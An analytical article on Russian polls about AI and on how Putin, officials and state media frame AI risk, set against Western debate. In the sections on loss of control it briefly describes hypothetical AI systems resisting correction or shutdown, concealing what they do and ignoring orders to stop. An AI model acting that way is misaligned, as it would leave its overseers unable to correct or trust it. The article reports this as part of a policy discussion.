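Almost half would ban AI from critical decisions, yet 32% named medicine as a field where AI could do the most good. These views are compatible if people want AI to read a scan and a doctor to decide on the treatment. In VTsIOM's July 2026 ethics survey, 67% wanted AI only in some areas of life, 19% wanted it everywhere and 9% opposed it altogether. All three figures were within 2 percentage points of those for 2023, so Russians' views on how widely AI should be used have hardly changed despite its rapid spread.

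Only 6% thought that AI could now make decisions in line with ethical and moral norms. VTsIOM's expert Oleg Mavrin told the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), in *No Morals at All*, that the public understood the technology's current limits fairly accurately. He said most people insist that a human make the final decision where mistakes have serious consequences. His reading is reasonable, because people can doubt that a machine has morals, and want it supervised for that reason, without being alarmed.

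In VTsIOM's ethics surveys, support for labelling products, images and decisions made with AI rose from 69% in 2023 to 73% in 2024 and 77% in 2026. More convincing fakes are a likely cause. The share of respondents worried that no photo, video or call could be trusted rose from 44.3% in the first wave of ROMIR and HSE's survey to 51.1% in the second.

Polls on labelling also show how much support for a rule depends on the question asked. When VTsIOM asked whether labelling was necessary, 77% agreed. When MAR Consult had respondents choose from a list of measures, 38% picked labelling. People can agree that labels are a good idea without giving up anything else, whereas a list makes them choose what they care about most. Odnoklassniki asked about images, and 47% wanted a label in every case, while 14% wanted one only if the image looked like a real photograph.

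The 360.ru poll found that 71% of respondents wanted neural networks under state control. They may have meant safety rules, or the state deciding what a chatbot may tell people. Two thirds of the same sample believed that AI's advantages outweighed its risks, so more than a third of all respondents must have held both views.

### Does experience reduce fear?

ROMIR's president, Andrey Milekhin, has argued that "practice wins over myths". ROMIR reported that in its study with HSE, the share of AI users rose from 27.3% to 39.2% between 2024 and 2025, and the share of regular users rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. Over the same period, worry about replacement at work fell by 5.4 points, and the share worried that technology was changing too fast for most people to master it fell by 3.2 points.

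Other worries also grew. The share concerned about companies or countries using technology unethically rose by 8.2 points to 49.5%. Worry about less human contact rose by 7.8 points to 55%, and worry about the loss of moral values and human kindness rose by 7.4 points to 48.6%. These increases suggest that practice with AI does not reduce every kind of fear.

The difference may come from what people learn by using AI. Someone who tries a chatbot at work soon finds out which parts of the job it does badly, and may stop worrying about being replaced. But using it doesn't reassure them about what corporations, governments or fraudsters will do with the technology, and seeing how easily it produces a convincing fake is a reason to worry more.

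The share of respondents concerned about technology's spread into daily life hardly moved (24.9% to 24.3%), though the portion who answered with a plain "yes" rose from 6.7% to 8.8%. ROMIR also emphasises that the unconcerned share grew from 39.5% to 42.6%, but this growth came mostly from people who had previously been neutral or unable to answer.

These totals can't prove that experience caused any of the changes. People who were already calm about AI may be the first to try it, and news about the job market could have affected users and non-users alike. ROMIR re-interviewed most of the same people, so it could run a better test by comparing those who started using AI between the waves with those who did not. The result would still apply only to the group the study recruited, people aged 18 to 65 with fairly advanced computer skills, and not to the older Russians who worry most about losing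 control of AI.

### How far the two readings can be reconciled

Question wording explains most of the difference between these results and the optimistic ones. The 25% in VTsIOM's comparison with Americans included only people who were mainly concerned. Adding the ambivalent brings the share who felt at least as much concern as excitement to 72%. Naked Science's 60% fits within that group, as does a majority for strict rules, since ambivalent people have good reason to want both the technology and limits on it.

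Russians' views of AI's benefits also vary with the wording of the question. In MAR Consult's survey, 38% agreed that the benefits *significantly* outweighed the risks, 31% tended to disagree and 31% couldn't judge. The 360.ru poll left out "significantly", and two thirds agreed. When VTsIOM asked about personal benefit, 64% answered positively. All three results are consistent with a public that expects AI to be useful on balance but is unsure by how much.

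Differences in samples explain less of the gap between 25% and 60%. VTsIOM's panel and the Naked Science poll both reached people online, so missing offline respondents can't account for it. Age can't account for it either, because even among the under-30s, the least worried group, 49% called the fear of losing control justified. People could have become more worried between May and November 2026, but no pollster asked the same question in both months, and the steady answers in VTsIOM's ethics surveys make a sudden change unlikely.

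Fedorov's claim about jobs conflicts with VTB's survey, and question wording does not explain the conflict. VTB asked directly, and about a quarter of respondents feared that AI would replace them. Almost 70% of the same sample would accept a humanoid robot at home to cook and clean.

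## How officials and state media present AI risk

Western researchers also disagree about the fear that AI will escape human control, which 60% of respondents in Naked Science's poll called justified. Those who take it most seriously expect companies to build systems more capable than people. Without hating anyone, such a system might pursue an aim its makers never intended and resist correction because a shutdown would keep it from reaching that aim. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell hold versions of this view, and in 2023 all three signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks engineers can build capable systems that stay under control. Timnit Gebru, who studies AI ethics, argues that talk of superintelligence distracts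 from the harm companies do with AI now. Some critics also suspect that companies warn about their products to advertise them.

Russian officials talk about AI risk too, but mostly about who owns the technology.

### The dangers Putin names

Vladimir Putin regularly speaks about AI at AI Journey, Sber's yearly conference in Moscow. Sber benefits from rapid AI adoption, so the setting favours optimism. At every conference from 2023 to 2026, Putin either warned against relying on foreign models or called for Russian ones.

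On 24 November 2023, Vladimir Putin said that foreign dominance of AI in Russia was "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible", AP reported. He objected to the ethics and norms of behaviour in systems trained on Western data. Meduza's *'Cancellation in the digital space'* (2023) reports that he also called Western models "xenophobic" and accused them of the "cancellation" of Russian culture.

On 11 December 2024, Putin argued that Russia needed its own AI research to protect its "worldview sovereignty", because the people who design algorithms are guided by their own values, language and history (Kremlin, *AI Journey international conference*, 2024). On 19 November 2025, he said that models could influence people's worldviews and that Russia could not allow "critical dependence on foreign systems" (TASS, *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*). *Russia's Putin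 calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reports that he wanted the task force to coordinate work on Russian generative models.

On 26 November 2026, Putin warned that outsiders could press a button and make everything stop working, or secretly use a program for their own ends, according to Kommersant's *Putin: AI Must Not Be Used Against Russia* (2026). He compared this with the foreign partners who "simply left" and put Russian enterprises in a difficult position. He also said that a model trained on foreign values conveys them to millions of people without their noticing.

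Putin also worries about Russia falling behind. In September 2017 he told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2024 he said Russia had a "direct duty" to compete in the global race to create "strong" AI, by which he meant technology that surpasses people in key activities. Izvestia's *Neural Stars* (Nefedova, 2026) summed up his latest speech as a call for mass adoption and a warning about the risks of lagging.

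On jobs, Putin mostly talks about adapting. Headlines alongside Vedomosti's *What Putin Said About AI Strategy, Sovereign Models and Bans* (2026) reported him saying that everyone would have to learn to work with AI and that AI could help Russia overcome the limits of its population. Izvestia ran a headline the same day about the prospect of replacing mid-level specialists. Automation solves a problem for a government short of workers, but workers may see it differently, and many expect help. In a MAR Consult survey reported by Open Systems, 40% said the state should bear the main responsibility for retraining people if AI replaced whole professions, while 12% left it to the individual. Of the 51% willing to retrain, four in five said they needed support.

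Some of Putin's other warnings are closer to everyday concerns. In October 2025 he told a human rights conference that digital technologies, including AI, carried "rather serious risks", according to Interfax's *AI development unlocks new opportunities for economic growth, while bearing serious risks* (2025). A month later he cautioned against using AI too much in areas such as education, according to TASS's *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*. In 2026 he called for protecting critical infrastructure from AI incidents. He also warned about "shadow" use of neural networks at work, according to Profile's *Putin Proposes Updating the AI Strategy* (2026). The term usually means that staff use them without their employer's approval.

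At the 2024 conference, Sber's head, German Gref, raised the issue of fraud, one of Russians' main worries. He said criminals were using AI to get at people's money through messaging apps, and that developers had a duty to make this impossible.

### What he has said about loss of control

In the 2024 speech, Putin said that a growing number of experts expected strong AI in the foreseeable future. He then turned to sovereignty and the duty to compete, whereas Hinton or Russell would have asked how people could correct such a system. He proposed an international session in Russia on the future of AI, partly to respond to "emerging challenges and risks", but did not name any. Later, discussing teachers, he said that people still defined all the main tasks, including AI's. He expected the line between AI assisting teachers and replacing them to blur, possibly quite soon, and expressed no alarm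 about it.

By November 2026 Putin was describing machines that already do much of this work. RIA Novosti's *AI Has Reached a Qualitatively New Level of Autonomy, Putin Says* (2026) quotes him on AI agents that pursue a goal set by a person, planning their work, connecting to other devices, analysing the information stored there and correcting their own mistakes. In the quoted passage he presented these abilities as progress, though they would also make an agent hard to stop if it were pursuing the wrong goal.

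Putin came closest to the Western argument in a February 2024 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He compared AI and genetics with nuclear weapons, said that nobody could stop the research, and predicted that countries would agree on rules once they recognised a threat from uncontrolled development. Many who fear losing control of AI think that an agreement at that point would come too late.

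Putin has also proposed international rules that would leave the final decision to a human, speaking at the Valdai Discussion Club, a forum for foreign policy experts, according to Life.ru's *Putin Calls for Defining What AI Cannot Do Without a Human* (2026). Most Russians would agree with him. Lenta.ru's *Putin Warns of Risks Linked to AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 80% said that in important matters such as medicine or finance, AI should help people without deciding for them. Another 13% would let AI handle simple tasks but leave difficult ones to people.

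Such a rule determines who approves a decision. It would protect a patient from an unsupervised diagnosis, but it wouldn't help much if a system concealed what it was doing or ignored an order to stop. Western researchers who warn of existential risk worry mainly about that kind of behavior.

### The national strategy

Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy on 10 October 2019. The Kremlin's *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019) ordered yearly progress reports and money from the federal budget. The strategy's principles include technological sovereignty and safety. Under the safety principle, nobody may use AI to harm people deliberately, and developers and users should reduce the risk of bad consequences. The strategy attributes the possible negative effects of strong AI to the social and technological changes that accompany it, and does not describe a system that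 people could no longer correct.

In November 2023 Putin announced a new edition of Russia's AI development strategy, with wider research on generative AI and large language models as its first concern, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. He signed it in February 2024. The new edition aims for at least 80% of citizens to trust AI by 2030, up from 55% in 2022. The state, which owns the pollster VTsIOM, has therefore promised to raise the same trust that VTsIOM measures. There is no sign that this affected VTsIOM's 2024 result, since 52% trusted AI that year, which left the government no closer to its target.

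In 2026 Putin proposed updating the strategy again, to run until 2036.

### The case for sovereignty and speed

Putin's case is strongest where it rests on experience. Foreign companies have left Russia, and a hospital or power company that relied on an American model could suddenly lose access. A foreign developer could also change a model's answers on political or historical questions without telling users.

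Sovereignty may be necessary for safety, because Russian officials can't inspect or correct a model if its developer is abroad and refuses to cooperate. RT's *Russia Must Control the Safety of Its Own AI Models* (2026) quotes Putin as saying that Russia must itself set requirements for the "safety, quality and behaviour" of its models. Slowing AI development in Russia would not slow it in the United States or China, and a country without serious models would have little say in international rules.

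Critics doubt that Russia is as independent in AI as its leaders say. Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* argues that Russian-made AI lags years behind Western systems and depends on Western hardware from the grey market. This dependence is a serious weakness, but Russia can keep using smuggled chips even if their maker objects, whereas a foreign company can cut off access to a model it hosts.

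A more basic objection is that owning a model doesn't make it controllable. Russian engineers could lose control of a Russian system as easily as Americans could of an American one, and a race leaves both with less time for testing. The task force Putin called for would be clearly responsible for developing Russian models. Life.ru reports that he also asked digital platforms, banks, business associations and the AI Alliance, an industry group, to draft proposals for the government on rules for how people and AI interact. These organisations understand the technology, but many would also be subject to the rules. Putin did not make anyone responsible in any of these proposals for checking whether people could stop a powerful model.

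### Law 243-FZ

The Federation Council, the upper house of Russia's parliament, approved a law on support for AI development (Law 243-FZ) in mid-July 2026, according to a Vesti headline dated 17 July. By comparison, 69% of MAR Consult's respondents wanted a law that would strictly regulate AI. Parliament may not have ignored this demand, since a support law could also impose duties on developers.

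On 30 July Vesti reported that the cabinet had prepared a new version of an AI bill, replacing strict oversight with measures to stimulate the industry. Vesti did not say whether this bill became Law 243-FZ. It still called the text a bill almost two weeks after the Federation Council's vote, which suggests separate legislation, but it may have been recalling older news. In either case, the government was loosening its approach while most respondents wanted a strict one.

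The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because MAR Consult did not ask people to choose between strict rules and faster growth. Some supporters of regulation might have answered differently if strict rules meant worse or more expensive services.

Law 243-FZ evidently left important questions open. Four months after the Federation Council's vote, Putin said that dealings between people and intelligent systems went beyond familiar legal categories and that there was too little experience of resolving such cases. According to another Life.ru headline, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said that the authorities would allow only Russian AI in sensitive areas. The measure with the most support in MAR Consult's survey was a ban on AI, whatever its origin, in critical decisions such as those in courts and medicine. Mishustin's rule could still allow a Russian system to diagnose patients by itself.

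### How state media cover the subject

Vesti, the state broadcaster's news site, presented VTsIOM's finding about personal benefit as majority support for AI. It wrote in the subheading that 64% of Russian citizens "supported" the spread of AI, but the article itself quoted VTsIOM correctly, mentioned internet users and included those who expected more harm.

Vesti also reports anxiety in Russia, however. Below the article, it linked to its report that 40% of young specialists in Russia feared automation, and to another on a study that found AI was not taking Russians' jobs.

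RIA Novosti reported accurately on the CNN poll of Americans and included the sample size and margin of error. It said that nearly nine in ten Americans were worried that AI might one day surpass human intelligence, and that about seven in ten thought their federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. RIA Novosti filed the story under world news and quoted no expert on whether the fear was reasonable, so readers did not learn why some scientists share the concern. The same evening, it ran an item on an expert who wanted fines for concealing AI incidents.

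State media treated Putin's remarks about the prospect of superhuman AI as news about progress. TASS's *Putin says 'strong AI' may appear soon* opened with technology that could outmatch humans in key activities, then reported his comments on reasoning and Descartes. This coverage and VTsIOM's headline about worried Americans and inspired Russians make superhuman AI look like an opportunity when Putin discusses it, while worry about it seems foreign. None of these reports dismisses Western warnings as a commercial tactic. These are only a few articles, and a systematic sample might show a different pattern.

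Coverage of the November 2026 speech shows that "risk" can mean different things. Lenta.ru's headline said Putin had warned of risks linked to AI, and the risk described in the article was that someone might switch Russia off. Life.ru mentioned human involvement in its headline but quoted a passage about adapting the law to plans for wide adoption. For readers abroad, Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) led with the spread of AI to all areas of the economy and people's lives. Life.ru and Izvestia carry notices that they receive financial support from the Ministry of Digital Development.

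These articles don't show whether such coverage makes Russians more optimistic. Editors may be following their readers' mood as much as creating it, and in ROMIR's study Russians' worries did not simply match the topics the media covered most. To test the effect properly, researchers would show randomly chosen people either Vesti's headline or an accurate one, then compare their views of AI. They could also follow a group of people for several years and record which news they read or watch.

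### Russians who depart from the official line

Some prominent Russians, including people close to the state, are more critical. Igor Ashmanov, a technology entrepreneur who has sat on the Presidential Human Rights Council, has warned for years about the power that officials and companies gain from citizens' data. Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, told state television in January 2019 that the Antichrist would be a person who controlled humanity through the worldwide web. He was talking about digital technology in general, and like Ashmanov he feared whoever would control it. Their warnings don't depend on a machine escaping control, and they could apply to a Russian system as well as an American one.

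In *Artificial Intelligence: Thirteen Theses*, the sociologists Rezaev and Tregubova (2026) argue that a capitalist economy, organised around profit, can't develop AI around universal human values. They also credit several scientists and entrepreneurs, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Gebru, with understanding the damage that unregulated use could do. VTsIOM published the article in its journal and the Russian Science Foundation funded the work, so at least some state-backed institutions evidently accept criticism of AI.

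Rezaev and Tregubova nevertheless reject the idea that AI itself threatens people. They think it has no destructive instinct and that the threat comes from other people who use it. Hinton and Russell could agree that AI has no such instinct, because their argument requires only a system that pursues the wrong aim and is hard to stop. The two sociologists allow that AI might reach its goals and then form "something like other goals" outside human beings. They give this possibility little weight, partly because they think language models are close to their limits and that engineers will never train them to human level. They submitted the article in August 2025, and the agents Putin described fifteen months later make those limits look much less certain.
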